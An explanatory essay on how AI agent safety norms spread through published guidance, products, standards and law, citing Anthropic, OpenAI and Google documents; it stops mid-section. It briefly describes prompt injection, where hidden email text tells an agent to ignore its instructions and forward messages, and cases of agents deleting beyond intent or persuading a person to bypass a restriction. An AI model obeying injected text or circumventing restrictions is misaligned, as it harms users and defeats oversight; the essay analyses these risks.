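# Setting safety norms for AI agents: publishing guidance or selling products

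## What does it mean to set a safety norm for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that directs its own steps and use of tools to reach a goal someone has given it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can send emails, change files, run code or spend money before its user looks at the result. A safety norm for agents is a practice that developers across the industry follow and expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it.

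A company that wants other companies' agents to be safer can try to set a norm by publishing advice, selling a product whose safeguards competitors copy, working through a standards body, or pressing for legislation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published advice on agents and also sells them, so it is a natural case for comparing the first two approaches. The comparison matters because selling agents may also speed up AI development, which some people think makes AI more dangerous.

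### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates a cycle of planning, acting, observing and adjusting with the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to read each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, choose a category, and submit the claim through the company's system. It works through those steps and checks the results. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit the agent does not know, its plan does not cover what to do next. It might then ask the employee whether it may open the company's expense policy, add what it finds to the plan, and continue until it has filed the claim or needs another decision.

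An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) uses this to distinguish agents from "workflows", in which programmers fix the sequence in advance. Software that always reads a receipt, categorises it and then submits it is a workflow, even if a language model does the reading.

Not everyone draws the line there. In *Building effective agents*, his note on that article, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" if it has harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, copes better with surprises and needs less supervision. Developers who disagree about which of their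 products are agents will also disagree about which products a norm covers.

### Where safeguards sit, and what they guard against

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts, and a developer can put a safeguard in any of them.

- The model does the reasoning. Its developer can train it to stop and ask when the user's wishes are unclear.
- The harness is the software around the model, which gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and applies limits. In the expenses example, it could hold a rule that no claim goes in until the employee confirms it.
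- Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or a payment system. A company can restrict a payment tool so that it pays only approved recipients.
- The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and networks the agent can reach. A sandbox, meaning a sealed-off area of a computer, keeps a mistake from spreading.

In a March 2026 submission to NIST, the US government's standards institute, Anthropic (2026) argued that most security testing concentrates on the model, while the harness and the environment do more to determine how much damage a failure causes. A model that obeys a hostile instruction can do little damage inside a tight sandbox, but a great deal if it has access to a company's files and stored passwords. However, a tighter sandbox also limits the useful work the agent can do.

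Some failures happen without an attacker. Anthropic gives the case of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the agent has stayed within its permissions.

Other failures come from prompt injection, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) describes as malicious instructions hidden in websites, documents or other content that an agent reads. An agent sorting an inbox might open an email containing text that instructs it to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An agent that complies sends the messages, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would. The user may never see that text, and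 Anthropic told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to tell such instructions from a tool's legitimate output.

A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out, offers some protection against both kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the software stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Prompts work best together with the sandbox, which limits what an action can touch once it runs. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

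Whether users see approval prompts depends largely on the default, which is how a product behaves if the user changes nothing. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex long had two choices. The default mode required frequent human approval, and a full-access mode removed the interruptions along with much of the oversight. Developers can also build defaults into the model. Shavit and colleagues suggest training agents to assume, unless told otherwise, that users would rather not have their money spent.

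### Asking before a consequential action

One safety norm, used as an example throughout, is that an agent asks a person before it takes a consequential action. In August 2025 Anthropic included a version of it in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, under the first of five principles, which is about keeping humans in control. The framework illustrates it with an agent that manages expenses and notices that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a human to approve before the agent starts cancelling them.

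The hard part is deciding which actions count as "consequential". Shavit and colleagues give the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction. Anthropic's submission to NIST lists dropping a production database (the live data a business runs on), deleting files in bulk and writing to a large mailing list. Claude Duet, an agent app that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, has a broader list. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Anthropic designed the app to ask before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting anything, and bars it from some actions, such as trading securities, even if the user approves.

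These lists mostly cover actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something in other people's eyes. Context also matters, since deleting a file may be routine in a scratch folder but disastrous in a shared archive. Anthropic concedes that the model often cannot determine which situation applies.

Developers can also follow the norm in different ways. An agent may ask at each step, or it may present a whole plan for approval, as Claude Code does in Plan Mode. A comparison of two products therefore has to cover whether each one asks the user, which actions it asks about, and what the user can see when answering.

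### Guidance, standards, defaults and law

The ways of spreading such a norm differ in who writes the rule and in how much force it has.

| Route | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A developer, research group or public body | Nobody | No formal penalty; possibly criticism |
| Standard | A recognised body, or a firm whose specification others take up | Firms that adopt it or whose customers demand it | Lost customers, or products that do not work with other firms' products |
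| Default | The firm that sells the product | That product's users, until they change the setting | Users face only the risk they have taken on; competitors face no penalty unless buyers prefer the safer product |
| Law | Legislators and regulators, with courts interpreting it | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders or liability for damages |

Unlike the other routes, changing a default immediately changes what a company's own users' agents do, without the company having to persuade anybody. But this does not yet set a norm, because other firms' agents change only if those firms decide to copy the default, which is as voluntary as following a published principle.

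The routes also overlap. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for connecting AI models to tools and data. In late 2025 it donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects. MCP lets the maker of a tool mark an action as destructive or irreversible, and a harness can use that mark to decide when to ask the user. A technical standard can therefore bring part of the norm into products whose developers have never read Anthropic's principles.

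Guidance can also acquire legal force. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed best practices would inform regulation, insurance contracts and how courts think about a "standard of care", the conduct the law expects of a reasonable and prudent party. If courts came to expect human approval for large payments, a developer who left it out could be liable for the resulting losses, even though the original guidance was not binding.

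### From one company's practice to a norm

For a practice to become a norm, other developers have to learn of it, adopt it, implement it properly and keep it when it becomes expensive. It can fail at any of these stages.

Developers can probably learn easily that an agent should ask before taking certain actions. It is harder to find out which actions should trigger a question, how to word it, and what went wrong in testing. Anthropic told NIST that government could help most by spreading practices that developers would otherwise rediscover "one costly lesson at a time".

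A developer who knows all this may still choose not to adopt the practice. Prompts interrupt people, and a firm may fear that customers will prefer a rival's agent that works without them. Anthropic says that incentives in the market for agent tools currently reward shipping fast and connecting broadly, and that there is no shared baseline for what is secure enough.

Poor implementation is harder to spot from outside. An agent that shows its user a line of code and asks "Allow?" has technically followed the norm, but the user may have no idea what the code does. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues asked how to give users enough context to judge an action, and whether minimum review times might stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". They also pointed out that a capable agent might get round a restriction, for instance by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action.

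Commercial pressure on a safety norm continues after firms adopt it. Anthropic observes that if an agent needs approval for every action, its user might as well do the task directly. Automated checks add costs. Shavit and colleagues estimated that using the same model to review everything an agent writes could double the computing bill, and they warned that firms in competitive markets might reduce monitoring to undercut each other's prices.

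It can be hard to tell whether a firm has kept a norm, because the answer may depend on the norm's purpose. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of the user, the default reviewer of actions on several plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A more reliable automated reviewer could prevent harm better than a tired human, but it cannot replace asking the user if the purpose is for a person to consent to what an agent does in their name. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves, so the company has not entirely given up on consent as a purpose.

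### What would show that a route caused the change

Publishing guidance or selling products has caused a change only if other firms' agents now have a practice that they would otherwise have lacked, or would have gained later. Suppose a company recommends that agents ask before making a payment, and five years later most agents do. This alone does not show that the recommendation worked. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the recommendation.

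The running example shows how easy it is to credit a norm to the wrong source. The framework Anthropic published in August 2025 cannot have given OpenAI the idea for Codex's approval mode, because OpenAI's researchers had recommended user approval for high-stakes actions in 2023. Even then, they called it a standard way to limit serious failures. At most, the framework could have affected something narrower, such as how soon a particular prompt appeared or which actions it covered.

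Resemblance is also weak evidence because developers of similar products get similar complaints from users and similar demands from corporate customers, so they may arrive at the same safeguard independently. Timing can rule out a cause, as it does here, but it can rarely establish one. Better evidence would be a distinctive detail that reappears elsewhere, such as copied wording or shared code, or an account by a rival's engineers of why they made the change. If firms that had never seen the guidance or the product adopted the practice just as quickly, then the guidance or product probably had little influence.

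A route may also deserve partial credit for a safeguard that would have come eventually. If it brings the safeguard forward by a year, agents are safer for that year.

### Acceleration and why it may be a cost

The same reasoning applies to the possible harm of selling agents, which is acceleration. Acceleration is how much sooner AI becomes more capable or more widely used because of an action. Revenue from a successful agent can fund research, which speeds up capability gains. Other businesses may also see its success and decide that agents are worth buying, which speeds up adoption.

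Many people would call this acceleration a benefit. Anthropic told NIST that agents already bring large productivity gains and that overly restrictive rules risk handing the lead to companies and countries that care less about security. Those who see acceleration as a drawback start from the premise that safeguards take time to develop. Anthropic made a similar point in the same submission, writing that safe habits of use always lag behind a new technology's abilities. Its example was that people took years to learn not to send credit card numbers by email. Shavit and colleagues add that as systems become more agentic, the effects of AI in general are likely to come sooner and be more pronounced.

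Suppose developers need three years to make human approval work well for agents that run a company's accounts, and that such agents are also three years away. If a product launch brings the agents a year sooner but doesn't speed up work on the safeguards, companies will use the agents for a year without adequate protection. If the launch also teaches developers enough to finish the safeguards a year sooner, there will be no gap. Anthropic's remark about safe habits supports both sides of this argument, because the company adds that these habits form through accumulated experience, which comes from use.

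The downside of a launch also depends on what would have happened without it. If a competitor would have released an equivalent agent a month later, the launch made such an agent available only a month sooner.

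## Why would a safety-focused company say it must sell agents?

Anthropic made its case for selling agents piecemeal between 2023 and 2026. Its earliest arguments were about frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and did not cover agents as products. Anthropic and its staff later applied the same reasoning to agents, mostly after Claude Code was on sale.

### From frontier models to agents

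Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Anthropic added that access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers must develop a model in-house to study its internal workings and training.

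This is a reason to build frontier models, but Anthropic was wary of selling them. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said the delay lasted about six months. The company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race, and he thought it had lost business by waiting.

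*Core views* does make part of the case for products. Anthropic argued that an organisation needs both research and the experience to build new safety findings into real systems quickly. But it had no particular kind of product in mind, and wrote that nobody yet knew whether future AI would act independently or merely generate information for people.

Amodei calls his theory of how Anthropic changes other companies the "race to the top". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he described it as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. He cited mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic published this research for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and other companies then set up their own teams. He said the work inspired some of them, while others didn't want to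 look irresponsible. He also asked recruits who had come for the interpretability work to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. When rivals catch up, Anthropic loses an advantage and has to find something new to lead on, which he counts as a success.

His other main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within a few months. Fortune (2025) reports that he contrasts this with a "race to the bottom", in which companies compete to release products as fast as possible regardless of the risks.

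Amodei's two examples of what rivals copied are a research programme and a policy document, neither of which is a product. Rivals may have paid attention only because Anthropic was competing with them for staff and customers, but that argument would apply equally to a company that sold chatbots and no agents.

Anthropic brought agents into the argument in its August 2025 framework, writing that their rapid spread made it crucial for developers like itself to build safe ones. It used Claude Code to illustrate several of the framework's principles. The most direct reasons for selling an agent come from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, from about May 2026, he said that Anthropic was unsure early on whether it wanted to build products at all, but that any product had to involve coding because that would help it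 build better coding models and study safety. Three months earlier, in Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said that Anthropic had released Claude Code early to study its safety in real use.

Cherny gave these accounts a year or more after Claude Code launched in February 2025, by which time it had become a large business. They may make the company's thinking at the time of the launch sound tidier than it was, especially as he also says the tool began as "a little hack".

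### The five premises

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Other firms will sell capable agents whatever one firm does.
2. Developers copy what people use more than what people write.
3. Only those who run agents at scale learn which safeguards work.
4. Customers, standards bodies and governments listen to leading suppliers.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the harm from added acceleration.

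The conclusion is that a company that cares about safety should sell agents widely. If any of the premises is false, the argument needs another premise to replace it.

If other firms would not sell capable agents anyway, a careful company could keep agents off the market, or at least delay them, by declining to build them. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that AI progress would probably continue and might trigger competitive races. In December 2025, Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted a blunter passage and attributed it to Anthropic. It describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Both statements are about AI in general, not agents specifically.

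For agents, the timing is less certain. Cherny told Platformer that before Claude Code there was a "product overhang", meaning that the model had abilities no product made use of. Coding tools at the time mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Any developer with a comparable model could have built a product that used those abilities, but nobody knows how much later one would have. Someone who gave up this premise could still defend selling agents by arguing that people should get used to weak ones before strong ones arrive.

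The claim that developers copy products more readily than written advice explains why Anthropic wouldn't just publish its advice. In *Core views*, Anthropic similarly suggested that other developers might invest in safety research if they saw that it makes models more valuable, and a popular product would presumably show this better than a paper. But Amodei's examples of interpretability and scaling policies suggest that publishing can influence developers too. Rivals may also copy whatever made a product sell, such as fewer interruptions, and leave out the safeguards. Even then, a safer agent still protects its own users if they would otherwise have used a riskier one.

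The reason Anthropic has discussed most is that it can learn about safety from how people use its products. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. He was talking about models in general, and about misuse that testers fail to anticipate. He hoped that monitoring one model would reveal early signs of what people might do with the next. Cherny applied the idea to agents. In Versolexis's transcript, he describes studying safety by examining the model's internal workings, testing it in the laboratory, and watching how it behaves "in the wild". Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* also reports that products give feedback on safety that laboratory tests cannot fully provide.

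The word "only" is too strong, though. In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic listed the main threats to agents, including prompt injection and corrupted memory. It said the list came from its own security research and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), not from observed incidents. A company could do much of that work without customers. A weaker premise is that firms with many users learn some things sooner, which could still matter if agents are improving quickly.

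Anthropic told NIST that because it develops both models and products, it encounters security problems at every level of an agent. It also said that large companies and regulated industries need security guarantees before they will use agents for sensitive work, so their purchasing pushes suppliers towards better safeguards. If so, a leading supplier can influence norms by showing buyers what to demand and governments what is practical. However, NIST collected these comments through a request for information, which a firm can answer without having a product. Selling agents therefore helps a firm influence officials this way only if they give more weight to a supplier's answer. If they do not, the argument for selling agents has to rely on rivals copying safeguards without outside pressure.

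Finally, the benefits have to outweigh the acceleration. *Core views* calls this a "difficult trade-off" but does not estimate either side. In 2023 Anthropic also warned that using AI in AI research could make progress especially swift, and cited models that write code as an early sign. Claude Code is a central part of that feedback loop. Cherny gave two reasons for choosing a coding product: studying safety, which is a benefit, and building better coding models, which at least partly counts as acceleration.

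Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced new sandboxing features for Claude Code in October 2025, nearly eight months after the product launched. Anthropic may have needed those months of use to learn what to build, which would support the claim about learning. But in the meantime, users had permission prompts but lacked the extra protection that Anthropic later thought worth adding.

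Whether selling agents does more good than harm depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In *Core views*, Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly good enough, and less depends on what Anthropic does. In the intermediate one, safety takes a large but achievable effort, and Anthropic's main job is to find safe methods and spread them. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control systems much smarter than people, and Anthropic's job is to warn people of the danger. The argument for selling agents is strongest in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, the earlier arrival of advanced AI is almost entirely harmful, and Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence against it.

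Someone who thinks acceleration is good does not need the last premise or the rest of the argument, since faster progress would already be a reason to sell.

### Five degrees of involvement

A company has several options between staying out of the market and selling an agent to everyone. One is to release a reference implementation, working code that shows other developers how to do something.

| Degree of involvement | Example from Anthropic | What it assumes |
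|---|---|---|
| Publishing only | The August 2025 framework | Developers act on written advice, and its authors can learn enough without users of their own |
| Building and testing without selling | Claude in 2022; Claude Code before February 2025 | Running agents teaches things that reading about them does not, but staff and testers are enough |
| Releasing an open protocol or reference implementation | MCP; an open-source sandbox | Developers adopt working code more readily than advice |
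| Limited release | The first version of Claude in Chrome, a browsing agent | Some lessons require outside users, but not very many |
| Mass sale | Claude Code | All five premises, including that popularity gets a product copied and its maker heard |

The assumption that rivals will sell agents anyway matters more for the rows lower in the table. A company that only publishes guidance causes little acceleration, so it has less need of the excuse that a rival would have caused it anyway.

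Anthropic tested Claude Code internally before selling it. According to Versolexis's transcript, Cherny said that staff used it for four or five months before the launch because Anthropic was not sure it was safe. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer dates the internal version to November 2024, closer to three months before the launch, although colleagues had already tried the prototype. Staff can find many technical faults this way. But engineers at an AI company can often read a command and see what it would do, so watching them would not show Anthropic how a bookkeeper responds to the same permission prompt.

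An open protocol can spread a safeguard even if its author has few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic said it created MCP as an open standard so that developers could design security into the infrastructure once, rather than patch it together for each deployment. Openness would also keep firms competing on the quality and safety of their agents rather than on who controls the connections. Cherny used the phrase "race to the top" for Anthropic's open-source sandbox, which works with other companies' agents as well as Claude Code. Of Anthropic's stated reasons, this comes closest to applying the phrase to a safeguard for agents, and Anthropic gave the sandbox away.

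Giving away a protocol can still accelerate AI, because agents are more useful when they can connect to more tools. Anthropic told NIST that open protocols preserve the competition between developers that has driven American AI progress. It meant this as a benefit, but anyone worried about acceleration would see it as a drawback.

Anthropic first gave Claude in Chrome to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to improve the safeguards, so a company can evidently learn something from a small release. But a small release can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in every 100,000 sessions. If a thousand people each use it ten times, the chance of seeing a failure is about 10%. If a million people each use it ten times, there would be around a hundred failures, but the company would be learning about the danger by exposing real users to it.

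Selling agents widely therefore has two advantages over a limited release. It provides evidence about rare failures, and it brings whatever influence comes from being a leading supplier. It also brings in money, which none of the five premises mentions. If safety research requires frontier models, somebody has to pay for them. In 2024 Amodei guessed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most frontier developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, and that this might pass $10 billion in 2026. This is a good reason for Anthropic to sell something, but it could also raise money by selling chatbots or access to its models, so a defender would have to show that those could not raise enough.

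### Critics and replies

In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the case unpersuasive because it leaves out incentives. He argued that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist it needs a long justification. He also asked why other developers would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

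Amodei's account of the race to the top addresses the second complaint, since companies that compete for staff and reputation have a reason to notice what a rival does. It addresses the first less well, because a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to adopt visible safeguards, but not necessarily to give up a profitable launch. In *Core views*, Anthropic said that its concern about acceleration shaped its governance and hiring. It also planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models, and to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. These measures are sensible, but announcing them does not show that they would survive the pressure Matuschak describes.

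Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (May 2026) questions whether the race to the top happened at all. Rival developers have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but pressure from regulators on all of them could explain the resemblance. Amodei would presumably reply that Anthropic's policy came first and the others followed within months, though timing alone rarely establishes a cause. Anthropic's example may also have helped regulators decide what to ask for, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

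Dubach also points out that Anthropic, which set out to raise its rivals' safety standards, became one of the most aggressive developers in scaling up its models, with a valuation of $380 billion. This exposes a weakness in the argument, which sets no obvious limit on growth. If influence comes from being a leading supplier, the careful company has a reason to grow whenever its competitors do. A defender could reply that a commitment to stop at a certain level of danger sets that limit, but this works only if the company would keep the commitment while its rivals carried on.

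Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to develop AI, attacked the idea that governments should listen to Anthropic. In Fortune (2025), a spokesperson called Amodei's support for regulation "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favour Anthropic over developers who release their models freely. The company said thousands of startups and open-source developers were already improving safety. Nvidia has its own interest, since it sells chips to many of those developers, but it is right about a risk in the premise about influence. A leading supplier that has the attention of governments can use it to promote good safeguards or to burden competitors, and the same rule might do both. For agents, there is some evidence against the charge, because Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation and so gave up control of a specification it could have kept.

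Selling agents is also very profitable, and people are right to be suspicious of an argument that recommends what a company would want to do anyway. Amodei told Kahn (2025) that the founders had no idea how Anthropic would make money. But even if commercial interest had shaped the whole argument, the truth of its premises would depend on what rivals, developers and governments do, not on who profits. The suspicion is a good reason to look for evidence from outside Anthropic.

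A deeper objection is that the premise about rivals can be self-fulfilling. If each developer sells agents because it expects the others to, each launch confirms the others' expectations, and all of them may move faster than any would have chosen. A company in this position might do more good by trying to arrange a joint slowdown than by trying to lead. The usual reply is that a developer that slows down alone lets less careful ones catch up. This is a strong argument against Anthropic stopping alone, but it does not show that developers could not agree to slow down together. People who accept everything Anthropic says about learning and influence could therefore still disagree about selling agents, depending on whether they think such an agreement is possible.

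## What does published guidance ask for, and do other developers follow it?

Publishing advice costs a company little, so if other developers follow it, the case for selling agents is weaker. They can follow it only if it is specific enough to act on. If two engineers can read the same sentence and disagree about whether their product complies, their company can claim to follow the advice without changing anything.

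### Advice on making agents work

When Anthropic published *Building effective agents* in December 2024, it was mainly telling programmers how to get good results. Anthropic advised them to find the simplest solution that works, which might mean not building an agent at all. It then described five patterns for workflows, whose steps programmers fix in advance:

- In prompt chaining, each call to the model works on the output of the last one. A model might write an outline, check it against some criteria, and then write the document.
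- Routing sorts incoming requests and sends each kind to its own process, so that refund requests and technical questions get different instructions.
- Parallelisation runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task to compare the answers.
- With orchestrator-workers, one model splits up a task and hands the parts to others. This suits tasks whose parts nobody can predict.
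- In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one model drafts and another criticises, and they repeat this until the draft is good enough.

These patterns are specific, and Anthropic noted that many take only a few lines of code. One can also serve as a safeguard, with one copy of a model answering the user while a second screens the request. Anthropic said this tends to work better than asking a single copy to do both.

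Its safety advice for agents themselves was much shorter. Agents cost more to run and their mistakes can compound, so Anthropic recommended extensive testing in sandboxed environments, "along with the appropriate guardrails". It added that agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints and that developers commonly set a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. But it did not specify which tests to run or which guardrails are appropriate.

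Anthropic's advice on tools was far more precise. While building a coding agent, the company found that the model made mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder. It changed the tool to require the full path every time, and the mistakes stopped. Other developers can copy that fix, but if they are told only to use appropriate guardrails, they still have to decide which ones they need and how to build them.

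### Anthropic's five principles

Anthropic's August 2025 framework is about safety throughout, but Anthropic presented its five principles as aims for developing its own agents. It hoped the principles could "help establish emerging standards" but, strictly speaking, asked nothing of other developers.

The first principle is to keep humans in control, which Anthropic illustrated with the agent that is about to cancel a company's software subscriptions. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Code, at the time, could read files in the folder where the user had started it but needed a person's permission to change any code or systems. Users could grant lasting permission for routine tasks. The approval requirement is the most precise rule in the framework, and anyone who installed Claude Code could check it. But it describes one product at one time, and a year later Anthropic made an automated check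 the default reviewer on several plans.

The second principle is transparency. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of customers who leave, and the agent starts contacting the facilities team about office layouts. The agent's messages look baffling until it explains that customers whose sales representatives sit in a noisy open-plan area leave at a 40% higher rate. Claude Code shows its plan as a to-do list, although Anthropic said it was still working out how much detail to show.

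Anthropic's third principle is that agents should be aligned with human values and expectations. As an example, it described an agent that is asked to organise some files and goes far beyond what the user wanted, deleting what it takes to be duplicates and rearranging every folder. Anthropic offered no rule to prevent this. It wrote that reliable measures of an agent's values are hard to build, and that the principles on control and transparency are especially important until such measures exist.

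The fourth principle is privacy. An agent might learn about a confidential decision while helping one department and reveal it while helping another. Anthropic's safeguards include letting users grant access to information once or permanently, and letting a company's administrators choose which outside services its staff can connect.

The fifth is security, which covers prompt injection and attacks that exploit weaknesses in an agent's tools. Anthropic described automated classifiers that look for injected instructions, and a directory of MCP tools it has reviewed. Tools in this directory must meet Anthropic's security standards. This is the only requirement the framework describes for other developers, and Anthropic can impose it only because it runs a directory they want to be in.

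### The April 2026 follow-up

*Trustworthy agents in practice* explains how Anthropic applied three of the principles to its products. Users of its apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent could be free to read a calendar but have to ask before sending an invitation. During training, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic reported that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt Claude only slightly more often. Other developers with enough usage data could calculate the same figures for their own agents.

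In the follow-up, Anthropic also made more direct requests. It asked other developers to publish evidence of how people use their agents and where the agents perform poorly. It asked standards bodies to maintain shared benchmarks, because there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they flag uncertainty. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. A developer that takes the security advice seriously therefore has no agreed score to aim for.

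### Guidance from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2023 white paper is more specific than the August 2025 framework in several places. In it, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, giving it sensible defaults, making its activity easy to follow, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to an accountable person, and keeping the ability to turn it off. They also discussed whether the model's developer, the company deploying it or the user should carry out each practice, which the framework does not do.

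Some of the suggestions are close to engineering requirements. An agent could "time out" until a person reauthorises it. Users could get a ledger of everything the agent has done. A user should be able to shut down an agent and any other agents it has started at any time. If the user stops an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, a message prepared in advance could warn the two people already invited that the meeting might not happen.

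Shavit and colleagues attached open questions to each of their seven practices and said these needed answers before anyone could codify the practices. None of the seven covers protecting agents from attackers who try to hijack them, though Shavit and colleagues expected this to require new practices. By 2025, both Anthropic and Google had made such protection a central part of their advice.

OpenAI later turned the idea of approval into a procedure. Its undated *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or a request for a human decision. OpenAI also recommends handing over to a person when an agent keeps failing. Its developer documentation includes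 code that pauses an agent until somebody approves or rejects an action, such as cancelling a customer's order.

Even this procedure leaves many decisions to the developer. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions until confidence in the agent grows, but does not say how much confidence is enough. By default, its software runs some safety checks while the agent is already working, to save time. The documentation advises developers to make the agent wait for these checks if starting first would be costly or risky.

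Google published its equivalent of Anthropic's framework three months earlier, in May 2025. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets out three principles: agents need well-defined human controllers, their powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe their actions and planning. It recommends requiring explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments or changing security settings. It also recommends logging the agent's inputs, tool use and outputs.

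A writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog mocked the second principle for stating the obvious, but then used it to judge MCP. The principle is more specific than its title suggests. Díaz and colleagues say that an agent built for research should have no power to change financial accounts, that no agent should be able to extend its own permissions, and that users should be able to revoke any authority they have given. Still, Google's summary of the paper calls it an "aspirational framework".

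All three companies recommend that a person approve high-stakes actions, and they give similar examples. This looks like a norm, at least in their published guidance. But their agreement makes it harder to tell which of them, if any, influenced other developers. If a small company's agent now asks for approval before making a payment, the company could have got the idea from any of the three, or from a customer's complaint.

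### What an outsider could check

Anyone with access to a product can check whether it follows some of these recommendations. Others concern work the developer does before release, which outsiders learn about only if the developer publishes it.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-stakes actions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Which actions trigger a question, but not whether users understand it |
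| Let users stop the agent | Anthropic, OpenAI | Whether it stops when told to, and what it leaves half-finished |
| Show plans and actions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Whether a record exists and matches what the agent did, but not whether it gives the real reasons |
| Make the agent identifiable | OpenAI | Whether a website can verify where a request came from |
| Keep confidential information separate | Anthropic, Google | Whether planted information leaks in a test, but not how often real information does |
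| Defend against prompt injection | Anthropic, Google | Whether particular attacks work, but not how the agent compares with others on a shared scale |
| Test in a sandbox before release | Anthropic | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the tests |
| Act as the user intended | Anthropic | Individual successes and failures, but no reliable overall measure |

Shavit and colleagues warned that displaying a model's written reasoning could give users a false sense of security. They cited early research showing that a model does not always rely on the reasoning it writes out.

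Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven yes-or-no questions, including whether users can oversee actions that involve critical systems and whether the developer has tested the agent against prompt injection. Google designed the checklist to start conversations inside a company. It doesn't collect or share the answers, so nobody can use them to find out how many developers follow the advice.

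### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what developers disclose. It covers 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were publicly available on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation and handle a variety of tasks. The 30 are 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

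Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites and published papers, and where they could, they opened accounts to look at the products. They did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Companies responded about 23% of the agents, but gave substantive comments on only four.

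Staufer and colleagues looked at eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, 240 in all, and found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Only 92 of the other 1,110 fields (about 8%) were empty. Developers evidently do document their agents, but they disclose much less about safety. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

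The figures on testing are worse:

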